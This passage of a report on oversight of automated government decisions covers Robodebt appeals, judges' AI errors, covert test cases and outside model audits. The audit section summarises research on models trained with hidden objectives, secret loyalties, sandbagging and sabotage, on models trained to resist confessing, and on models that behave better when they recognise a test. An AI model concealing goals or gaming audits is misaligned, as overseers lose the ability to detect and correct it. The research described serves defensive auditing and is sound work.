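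The rulings did not reach the people who could have acted on them. The Royal Commission found that the department's top official was never told about them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Goulburn Post reported that one of her colleagues had warned in an email that failing to appeal against a ruling that wiped out a debt would "open up Pandora's box".

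Other checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating within the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation. Carney left the tribunal in September 2017 and criticised the scheme in a journal article the next year. The department sought outside legal advice in response to the article and another tribunal ruling. The draft advice in August 2018 was that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The scheme in this form ended only after the government's Solicitor-General gave similar advice in September 2019, two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

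The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devoted a section of its report to the checks that might have stopped the scheme. Class members received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and a court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Services Australia expects to make the first of the new payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion.

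Robodebt is also evidence that appeals are a good way to find out what is wrong with a method. A random sample could have shown that many of the debts were wrong, but Carney explained from a single file why the method itself was unlawful.

### Making appeals harder to ignore

The first remedy is to publish rulings. Australia's new Administrative Review Tribunal, in place since October 2024, must publish any decision that involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy or administration. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can take a case that raises a wider issue, and its ruling normally becomes guidance that other members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou thinks the old tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had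 these powers.

Kyrou also notes that an agency can avoid an unwelcome ruling by offering the claimant a good settlement, which the panel would then probably just approve. He says the president could still alert ministers and refer the issue to an advisory council for investigation. Agencies should also publish how many cases they settle and on what issues, because a run of generous settlements about one system may indicate that the agency expects to lose.

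Publishing a ruling does not guarantee that an agency will follow it. In August 2024, a ruling by the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services had recalculated another group of debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that in October the department announced it would keep reviewing those debts according to its own reading of the law. This time both the ruling and the refusal were public, so critics could respond at once. An agency that disagrees with a ruling should appeal, so that a higher court settles the question for everyone.

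Agencies also need to track reversals. The Ombudsman examined four large Australian agencies and found that none had a public, agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal cases. It recommends that senior managers receive quarterly figures on caseloads, time to resolution, decisions overturned, settlements and withdrawals. To find a faulty AI system, an agency has to break these figures down by system and version and record the reason for each reversal. Suppose one tool handles a tenth of an agency's refusals and its reversal rate jumps from 56% to 77%. If its refusals are appealed as often as the others, the agency's overall rate rises by only about two points, which looks like chance.

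People can't challenge a system they don't know about. The Royal Commission recommended that departments say on their websites when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) accepted this but listed the work as ongoing. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would require agencies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

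A statement in the decision letter would be more useful than one on a website, because everyone affected would get the letter. It should name the system, list the data the system used about the person and explain how to correct any errors. Recipients with the same complaint could then find each other, and a lawyer with ten letters could see that they came from the same system.

Finally, an agency should not collect a debt while the person is disputing it. Michigan seized Grant Bauserman's tax refund even though he had protested in time. Someone who has already lost the money may need it too badly to wait for a hearing, or may accept a bad settlement. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia not collect during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it. The government accepted this recommendation too, and was still working on it in November 2024.

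Some people who do owe money will appeal just to delay paying. If the people rightly refused in the earlier example became three times as likely to appeal, appeals would rise from 180 to 340 and the reversal rate would fall from 56% to 29%, even though the agency was making just as many mistakes as before. The tribunal would need more staff, and the agency would have to set a new baseline before drawing conclusions from the figures. That is still better than taking money from people who don't owe it, and the agency can collect later from those who do.

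### When judges use AI

Courts hear many of the appeals against agencies, and some judges now use AI themselves. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors introduced by AI.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company. A defence lawyer then pointed out that the opinion contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers noticed that his order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law, and Wingate replaced it with a corrected version.

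Neither judge said at first that AI was involved. Both acknowledged it in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Neals put his ban in writing, and Wingate began to require a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cases it cites.

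The body that administers the federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. It allowed judges and staff to use AI but warned them not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and told them to verify what the tools produce. It left individual courts to set their own policies.

These errors surfaced because each case had opposing lawyers with the time and motive to check every line. In many other cases, nobody checks. A tenant facing eviction may have no lawyer, and a person sued over a debt may not turn up. If an AI tool invents a precedent in such a case, the loser is unlikely to notice and the winner has no reason to object.

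The errors were also easy to prove, since anyone can look up a quotation. It is much harder to show that an AI summary of 2,000 pages of evidence left out testimony that favoured one side. The summary is not normally part of the court record, so an appeal court does not see it. American appeal courts also accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, which protects the findings that a slanted summary could distort.

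An agency's auditors could ask for the prompts and drafts. But a government that could inspect a judge's unfinished reasoning could use it to pressure the judge. Judicial independence protects litigants, including those suing the government, so courts have to do much of this checking themselves. A court could keep sealed logs of AI use and have retired judges examine a random sample of closed cases, including some in which litigants had no lawyer. The retired judges would check each citation against its source and each finding against the evidence. The court could publish the error rates without naming judges.

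England and Wales rely mainly on individual judges to check their own use of AI. Official guidance, first issued in December 2023 and updated in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for everything published in their name. It tells them to check AI output for accuracy and keep confidential information out of public chatbots, and it advises against using AI for legal research they can't verify independently. These precautions are sensible, but the guidance also says that judges generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so the parties may never learn that AI played a part.

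### Are appeals and published reasons enough?

Some lawyers would say that courts need no new checks. Judges give their reasons in public, the losing side can challenge those reasons, and a higher court can correct mistakes. Law clerks have drafted opinions for generations, and nobody has demanded to know which paragraphs they wrote. On this view, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the first draft if the reasoning is sound.

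The two American cases partly support this. Lawyers caught the errors quickly, and the courts withdrew both rulings within weeks. The unpublished rulings on Robodebt, by contrast, had no effect on the scheme for years. Where both sides have competent lawyers and the error is visible in the ruling, the existing system works well, and a requirement to disclose every use of AI would add little.

The comparison with clerks fails when many judges use the same model. A clerk's bad habits affect one judge's cases, but a widely used model that tends to give too little weight to a certain kind of witness could bias thousands of rulings in the same direction, and each might look reasonable by itself. An appeal court reviews one case at a time, so it would struggle to see the pattern. Published reasons would not reveal it either, because a model can write plausible reasons for either outcome.

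Only a comparison across many cases can detect that kind of influence. Dane County had to randomise hearings to find out how a risk score affected a judge's decisions. A court that gives its judges an AI assistant could similarly randomise which cases they may use it in.

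## Red teams and covert test cases

Pilots, random samples and appeals use real cases, so they reveal a failure only after a real case has triggered it, often harming someone. Testers who invent cases can look for a failure directly, and they know the right answer because they wrote the case.

Invented cases can test the model or the institution around it. A *red team* is a group that tries to make a system fail so that the agency learns its faults, usually by working with the model itself before launch. A *covert test case* is an invented application or query with a known right answer, which testers send through the normal process without warning. It tests the whole process from the client's first contact to the final decision, including the staff who read the model's output.

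The institution can fail even when its software works, and a test of the software alone would miss that failure. In late 2024, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, applied for subsidised health insurance through two brokers, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. According to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), the brokers' software flagged both numbers as unverified. The brokers then phoned the government's call centre, and both applications went through.

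### Testing the model

The red team starts from the tool's written objective and lists the failures it fears most. For an AI case reader that checks benefit claims, these might include treating irregular wages as hidden income, misreading a blurred pay slip, and agreeing with a caseworker who wrongly suspects fraud. Caseworkers and claimants' lawyers can add to the list because they know where earlier systems went wrong.

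The team then writes cases for each failure it fears. Two specialists in the rules should agree on the right answers before anyone runs the cases, because a fluent wrong answer from the model might persuade them. Some cases should deserve a flag, because otherwise a tool that clears everybody will pass.

The team also needs a severity scale, such as this one for a benefits agency:

| Severity | Effect on the client | Example | Response |
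|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confusion | A letter gives the wrong office hours | Fix in the next update |
| 2 | Extra work | The tool asks for a document that is already in the file | Fix within a month |
| 3 | A delay or a loss that the client can recover | The tool sets a family's benefit too low | Fix before wider use |
| 4 | Loss of income, or an accusation | The tool advises stopping an eligible family's benefits | Keep out of use until it passes a retest |

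The agency should agree the scale before the test, so that an office eager to launch the tool cannot call a serious failure minor.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the team has to run each case repeatedly. The arithmetic is the same as for random checks of decisions. If a model gives a harmful answer in 5% of attempts, ten runs will still miss the fault about 60% of the time.

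After a fix, the team reruns every case, since the change may have broken something that used to work. It also adds cases the vendor has never seen, because a vendor can get a model to pass 50 known cases without fixing the underlying fault. Each case needs repeat runs. If a model used to fail a case in 20% of runs and now passes 20 times in a row, it has almost certainly improved, but it could still be failing up to 14% of the time.

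### The Pentagon's medical exercise

The US Defense Department tested language models for medical use in this way in autumn 2024 and announced the results in January 2025. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that more than 200 participants, including clinicians and health-care analysts from across the military, compared three popular models. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* reports that the department's AI office ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, and tested the models on summarising clinical notes and answering requests for medical advice. Participants volunteered and worked with fictional patients. The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias.

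The participants recorded more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics. Officials disclosed little else about the findings.

Using clinicians was a strength, since it takes medical training to notice that a well-written summary has left out something important. But the 800 findings don't give a failure rate without the number of attempts. If the participants held 2,000 conversations, up to 40% produced a finding, but if they held 20,000, at most 4% did. Several findings may also describe the same fault, and the count gives equal weight to a missed drug allergy and a clumsy phrase. The exercise is good evidence that the models had faults worth examining before any medical use, but it does not show how dangerous they were.

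The department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools, and DefenseScoop reported that the department was writing a playbook so that other parts of the military could run their own exercises. The datasets could be more useful than the original findings, because the department can run them on each new model. An agency should keep some of its test cases private, though, since vendors can train their models on public ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to make such testing routine, with safety thresholds in procurement, adversarial tests before deployment and benchmarking throughout a model's life.

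### Invented applicants for health insurance

GAO has run several rounds of tests in which fictitious applicants applied through the government's health insurance marketplaces. People use the marketplaces to buy private insurance, and the government pays insurers part of the premium for those who qualify. An automated system compares each applicant's details with official records, and the marketplace asks for documents when the two do not match. The system matches records without using a trained model, but an AI system could do the same job and be tested the same way.

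GAO reported on the first round in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2015). Two reports from September 2016 share that main title, one on coverage for 2015 and the other for 2016.

| Coverage year | Invented applicants for subsidised plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 11 approved |
| 2015 | 10 | 10 approved, although 8 had failed the first online identity check |
| 2016 | 15 | 15 approved, although 3 policies never took effect because the first payment did not go through |
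| Late 2024 | 4 | 4 approved |
| 2025 | 20, including the same 4 | 19 approved, 18 still covered in September 2025 |

No check stopped the twentieth applicant in 2025. The investigators gave up on that application because the broker stopped responding.

An initial approval doesn't by itself prove an error, because the law requires the marketplaces to grant coverage while they resolve a mismatch in someone's records. In late 2024, the deadlines for sending documents fell after the coverage year had ended. The stronger evidence is that 18 invented people still had coverage in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in subsidies. The marketplace had cancelled coverage for only one, for failing to prove citizenship. Testers therefore need to write down the right answer for each stage of a case, including when the agency should ask for proof and what it should do if none arrives.

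In the 2016 round, the investigators varied what they sent so they could tell which stage was failing. The marketplaces asked 11 of the 12 applicants with active policies for documents. Five sent everything, all of it fake, and kept their coverage. Three sent only some of what was requested and also kept it. Three sent nothing, and only one of them lost coverage. Accepting fake documents and failing to follow up on missing ones are separate faults that need different fixes. Federal officials told GAO that extended deadlines could explain some of the outcomes. According to GAO, officials had already explained in the 2015 round that staff checked documents only for obvious alterations.

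Following a case to the end can also reveal faults nobody thought to look for. In 2024, one of GAO's invented applicants received a notice that the marketplace had confirmed the applicant's income from the documents provided, but GAO had provided none. In the 2014 round, GAO reported, investigators also tried to get in-person help for six more invented applicants and failed in five of the attempts, so honest applicants may have had the same trouble.

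### Using covert cases on an AI system

A single covert case could have exposed the worst fault in MiDAS. Testers could have submitted a claim from an invented worker who lost a job partway through a quarter. MiDAS should have paid the claim, but it would have averaged the wages across the quarter and alleged fraud. Because it applied a fixed rule, it would have done the same to every claimant with that pattern of work.

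An AI case reader needs more cases and repeated runs, because it may treat similar files differently. A first set might include these:

| Invented household | Right answer | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| High wages for six weeks, then none | Pay in full | Averaging of income |
| Two identical families, one paid $500 a week and the other $1,000 every two weeks | Same benefit for both | Bias against irregular pay |
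| The same facts in English and in Spanish | Same benefit for both | Errors in translation |
| Correct pay slips, but a typing error in the employer's report | Correct the record and pay | Treating a discrepancy as fraud |
| A second job that the applicant concealed | Flag for an investigator | Missed fraud |

Honest claimants are harder to invent than dishonest ones. The marketplace investigators wanted their fictitious applicants to fail the record checks, so it didn't matter that they had no records. A fictitious worker who should qualify for benefits needs a wage history and an employer the agency can contact. The agency that holds the wage data could create test records under reserved identities. Testers could also take closed cases in which a tribunal has settled the right answer, change the names and details, and put them in the normal queue.

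The extra effort is worthwhile because an agency that tests only with impostors can improve its score only by refusing more people. In September 2026 the Trump administration announced it had removed 760,000 people from marketplace insurance, alleging fraud and improper enrolment. Appleby (2026), in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some Back*, reports that officials have since reinstated a small number who should have kept their coverage, and that more may follow as people discover they are uninsured. Some policy experts wonder how many legitimate customers lost insurance because they didn't open a letter or answer a call. Before a mass cancellation, an agency could test for such wrongful removals with an invented customer who qualifies for coverage but misses one letter.

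A benefits chatbot is easier to test because testers don't need supporting records to ask it a question. They can ask questions through the public website, as reporters did with New York City's business chatbot, and compare the replies with answers that specialists wrote beforehand. They should ask each question in several wordings and languages, and then follow the advice. If the advice is to upload a certain form, they should upload it and see whether a caseworker accepts it.

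Someone with legal authority over the programme should approve any covert test cases, which should never use a real person's identity. A person outside the programme should keep a sealed list of the cases so that the agency can later remove them from its statistics and from any data it uses to train models. In court, an invented lawsuit would deceive a judge and waste a hearing, so courts need a different method, such as running their AI assistants on closed cases with altered facts.

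### Why a failed test is not an error rate

The marketplace approved 19 of GAO's 20 invented applicants for 2025. GAO warns that its results cannot be generalised to all enrolments. Investigators chose the cases to probe particular controls, and the damage depends on how many real people exploit the same weakness, which the test doesn't measure. If 95% of applicants with invented identities get through, 20 such applicants a year would lead to 19 wrong approvals, and 20,000 would lead to 19,000.

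To learn how often real customers were involved, GAO searched the enrolment data and found about 29,000 Social Security numbers with more than 365 days of subsidised coverage in 2023, which should be impossible for one person. One number had over 71 years of coverage across more than 125 policies. These were only 0.21% of the numbers that received subsidies. The fraud rate could be lower, because some of them were probably typing errors, or higher, because the search would miss an invented number that someone used only once. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) later cited at least 160,000 applications for 2024 that probably contained changes the customer had not authorised.

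If a covert test case shows that an AI tool misjudges irregular wages, the agency can use its logs to find every real case with irregular wages and recheck a random sample of them. The agency could then estimate how many people the error has affected.

Passing tests doesn't prove a system is safe, because testers can only write cases for failures they have thought of. Recent models may also behave better when they recognise a test, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Covert cases reduce this problem because they arrive by the same route and in the same format as real ones, so the model and staff have less reason to treat them differently. If a tool does much better in announced tests than on similar covert cases, the agency should rely on the covert results.

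### Who should run the tests and see the results

The office that bought a system has reasons to test it gently, because a serious failure delays the launch and embarrasses whoever chose the vendor. If the red team reports to that office, the office can pick easy cases, score failures as minor or withhold the report.

Covert tests of security guards suggest that a lack of follow-up can be just as damaging. The Federal Protective Service oversees about 13,000 contract guards at US federal buildings and regularly sends its own testers past them with prohibited items. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that the guards missed the items in about half of 488 such tests between 2020 and 2023. GAO investigators then carried a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife past guards in 27 tests, and the guards missed the item in 13. Because the two rates were similar, the service's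 testers appear to have reported a realistic failure rate.

But the service learned little from its tests. Staff recorded similar outcomes as a pass in one test and a failure in another. They gave "human factor" as the reason in more than 80% of cases, sometimes when their own notes pointed to the equipment. The service also let the guard companies choose the retraining, and some guards who had missed an explosive device in a test received unrelated training on screening sensitive areas of the body. In August 2023 the service began requiring the companies to get its approval for their retraining plans.

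Outside testers cannot guarantee that an institution will fix the weaknesses they find, either. For GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), investigators carried a multi-tool with an illegally long blade into 30 Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities, and staff missed it every time. At one facility the metal detector went off, but nobody questioned the investigator. In 25 of 26 tests, nobody confronted an investigator who sat in a waiting room drinking from a bottle labelled vodka. The department already knew about such weaknesses from its own risk assessments. For more than 80% of the recommendations in those assessments, it had not recorded whether it would act, and it still had not carried out improvements that GAO recommended in 2018.

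GAO wrote that the department had provided no comments on the report, but the department's press secretary told a reporter that it had. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* (2026) reports GAO's explanation that a message accepting the recommendations arrived after the report had gone to the senator who requested it.

For an AI system, the staff who run the programme should help list the failures to test for, since they know the programme's weak points. A team outside the buying office should choose the cases and score the results. It should send the full report to the programme's manager, the head of the agency and the inspector general at the same time, so that no one office can suppress it. The manager should reply in writing by a fixed date, and the team should then retest with new cases.

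Managers should be slow to punish a caseworker who mishandles a covert case. Staff who fear a trap may start to refuse or refer any unusual case, which would most hurt honest people with complicated lives. The fault may also lie in the software or the instructions, as it sometimes did with the guards.

The public should learn how many cases the team ran, how many failed and how serious the failures were. Details that would help someone commit fraud can stay private, at least until the agency has fixed the fault. GAO did this with its guard tests, issuing a restricted report in January 2025 and then, in March, a public version without the sensitive details.

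## Outside audits of the model and the whole system

Red teams and covert test cases are not well suited to explaining a failure or finding a tendency that somebody has deliberately hidden in a model. An *outside audit* is an examination by people who neither built nor run the system, with a stated level of access to it. That access largely determines what they can find, so readers of a favourable report should first check what access the auditors had.

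### What each level of access can reveal

| Access | Bad tendencies in the model | A poor target | Misuse by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only: auditors send the model questions or invented cases | Open ones, such as flattery, but rarely hidden ones | Only if it leads to plainly wrong answers | No |
| Outputs with case data: real results, matched with clients' details | Patterns of error, but not their cause | Yes, if the data include ground truth | Only if logs separate the model's recommendation from the official's decision |
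| Model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and training data | The best chance of finding hidden ones | Yes, if it shaped the training, but not if a manager set it later | No |
| Full workflow: records, interviews and staff decisions at every stage | Only their effects, unless auditors can also examine the model | Yes | Yes |

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. Auditors would not learn of a disciplinary policy like the one alleged at Humana by examining the model's weights, or find a hidden tendency in the model by interviewing every caseworker.

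The right kind of audit depends on the system. MiDAS applied fixed rules, so case files and interviews would have been enough to audit it. For a chatbot that thousands of officials use, the audit should also include the model itself, and one model audit can serve every agency that uses the same version.

### The search for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of model audits, which was set up as a game. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed the automated scorers used in training would reward, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. An agency should worry about this kind of objective because a model that aims to score well in training might also do well on the agency's tests.

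*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes audits in which three teams with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal what it was hiding, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One trick from the game was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can work because a model may have learned to hide information only when it answers as the assistant.

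Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure might reflect the team rather than the access. But query access was again not enough in a later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. That game had only ten models, so it can't give a reliable detection rate either.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often a method works. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, training-data search and tools for examining the model's internals solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised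 the success rate to 42%. Success again depended on access to the training data and the internals. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the rates may be lower on other models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the versions not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

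| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format* | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages* | 53.2% |
| A forced opening for the model's reply* | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjustment of the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

(* A second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent.)

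The last two tools did worse than chat alone, partly because they produced false leads that the agent pursued. For example, models adjusted towards honesty often reported faults they did not have.

A success rate of 58% is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest group had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.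 Nobody knows which group a real hidden tendency would resemble.

The three best tools only send text to the model, which seems to contradict Marks and colleagues' result. But an ordinary chat window offers none of these tools, so an agency that wants its auditors to use them should write access to them into the vendor's contract. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent no training data to search, and the agent often failed to use evidence from the model's internals. In one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool found internal features about the format of such tests, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

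Some planted behaviours may have been too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and far more often than the unmodified model did. The paper's method worked on all seven.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) also reports a perfect score. In all six runs, an analysis of the model's internals gave the top rank to the feature for a planted objective, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. But the researchers found these features by comparing conversations where the objective appeared with ones where it didn't. An auditor who could already sort conversations that way would have solved much of the problem.

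An automated auditor can also detect sabotage in individual conversations but omit it from its overall report. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless models. They did not teach the saboteurs to evade audits. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who read its reports and the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours, but the auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports left it out, and milder misbehaviour obscured it in the averages. An agency that commissions an automated audit should therefore ask for the most suspicious conversations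 as well as the scores.

The auditor's set-up affects the scores too. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for cheating on impossible programming tasks. In Petri, one model invents a scenario, the tested model responds, and other models score the response from 1 to 10. For one pair of models, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the researchers gave the auditing model real software to draw on. For another pair, it rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when they gave the auditing model records of how the tested model had behaved on a similar test. A short description of that test, without the records, produced most of the increase. A vendor could exploit this by choosing the set-up that makes its model look best, so auditors should choose several set-ups in advance and publish all the results.

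### Amsterdam: running outsiders' code on protected data

An audit of the model alone can't show how it treats real clients, and the case data that would show this are usually confidential. When journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for material on Smart Check, the city's welfare-screening model, the city immediately handed over code and documentation, but European data protection law barred it from sharing individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This arrangement may be the first of its kind.

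The totals were counts of right and wrong flags in the training data, the trial run and the live pilot, with applicants divided in eight ways, such as by gender, citizenship and parenthood. The journalists could use them to calculate measures of fairness that the city had not chosen. They found, for example, that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people before the city corrected it for nationality, and that the correction widened this gap.

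The arrangement depends on trust, because the city could have returned wrong or invented numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. The city's inability to fully reproduce its own results was a bigger weakness. It could not recreate its original split between training and test cases, and a model looks more accurate than it is if training cases slip into the test. The figures for the corrected model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same.

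An agency can avoid much of this by saving every dataset, model version and list of test cases when it first uses them. It can also give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Auditors could then confirm that officials had run the tests on the right files. A statistician bound by confidentiality could check the totals by recounting a random sample of cases on the agency's premises.

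The ground truth came from the city's own investigators, and the city admitted that its way of labelling applications as worth investigating was open to interpretation, so even exact totals would not have settled which flags were right.

### Barcelona: auditing a whole employment service

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed candidates through the entire process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who chooses keywords and filters. TalentClue, a commercial platform, searches the candidate database and returns profiles. The analyst shortlists some of these, and the employer decides whom to hire. The audit divided this process into seven stages and covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

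The overall result looked fair, as women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different. The table shows women's chance of reaching a shortlist divided by men's. A US guideline treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
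|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The salary figures must leave out many vacancies, because the overall shortlisting rate for men, 11.89%, is higher than the rate in any of the three salary bands.

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, a drop that a test of the search platform alone would have missed. The audit also found little information that could explain the drop. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, whom the search left out, or why an analyst rejected someone. Neither the agency nor the auditors had access to the vendor's matching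 method or any fairness tests it had run.

The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people in that age group make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Either the service failed to reach them, it excluded them, or somebody removed them from the data.

Galdón-Clavell concludes that auditing a model by itself can be insufficient. The conclusion is right, but this audit is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Nobody tested TalentClue's model separately, so the main contrast is between a total and its breakdown, which anyone with the case data could have calculated. The hiring total is also doubtful, because the agency does not systematically learn whom employers hire. The missing records are the strongest evidence for examining the whole workflow, because only people who studied how the analysts worked would have noticed them.

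The audit could not establish whether the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates caused the gaps. It had no data on qualifications or experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. The same person can appear in many of the 497,000 pairings, so the results are less certain than if each pairing involved a different person. At least one published figure can't be right. The agency reportedly forwarded 0.077% of 242 candidates from outside the EU to employers, but a single person would be 0.4%.

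An audit's result can also depend on the year it covers. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of 2017 alone would have made the service look far more biased than an audit of 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, but the gap shrank by much more.

### Loyalty to an official or a developer

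An audit is least likely to succeed when the people who control it would rather not know what it finds. This could happen when a model has a *hidden loyalty*, meaning that it tends to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could only query the models found nothing unless they knew whom the model favoured, and usually missed the loyalty even then. Screening the training data worked better, though it became less precise as the share of tainted examples fell. Auditors who suspect a hidden loyalty should therefore ask for the training data. They also need a way to confirm that the data are complete, because a developer that planted the loyalty could remove the evidence.

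The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US executive branch has good reasons to look for models that favour their developer or a foreign power, but no such reason to look for models that favour the administration, so it cannot be relied on to do so. The Foundation says that every institution now able to evaluate the most advanced models belongs to the executive branch. That branch also buys the developers' products, licenses exports of the chips they need and enforces competition law against them. A developer could guess what its evaluator would like and make its model favour the administration without being ordered to. The Foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator within the Government Accountability Office or a new body, with legal authority to test the models that government uses.

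Evaluators should work both inside and outside the executive, because a loyalty is harder to hide from two evaluators who answer to different people. The best objection to putting the outside evaluator under Congress is that Congress has loyalties too. When one party controls both branches, its leaders in Congress may be no keener than the president to expose a model that favours their side. The evaluator would also need the executive's cooperation to examine classified military systems, where a hidden loyalty could be most dangerous. And the executive changes hands, so a new administration would have every reason to look for a model loyal to the last one. These are good reasons not to rely on Congress alone, but an evaluator outside the executive is still needed.

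The Foundation gives no example of such a loyalty in a model that a government uses. It urges independent researchers to start testing commercial models now. Most of these researchers could only query the models, which the Foundation itself says is not enough to find a well-hidden objective. Their tests could expose open bias but not rule out a hidden loyalty.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

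In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer private auditors, either companies or non-profits, working under public rules. They doubt that governments alone would have the expertise and speed to keep up with AI developers, and they don't want developers to audit themselves. Under their proposal, an oversight body with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. The proposal has four levels of assurance.

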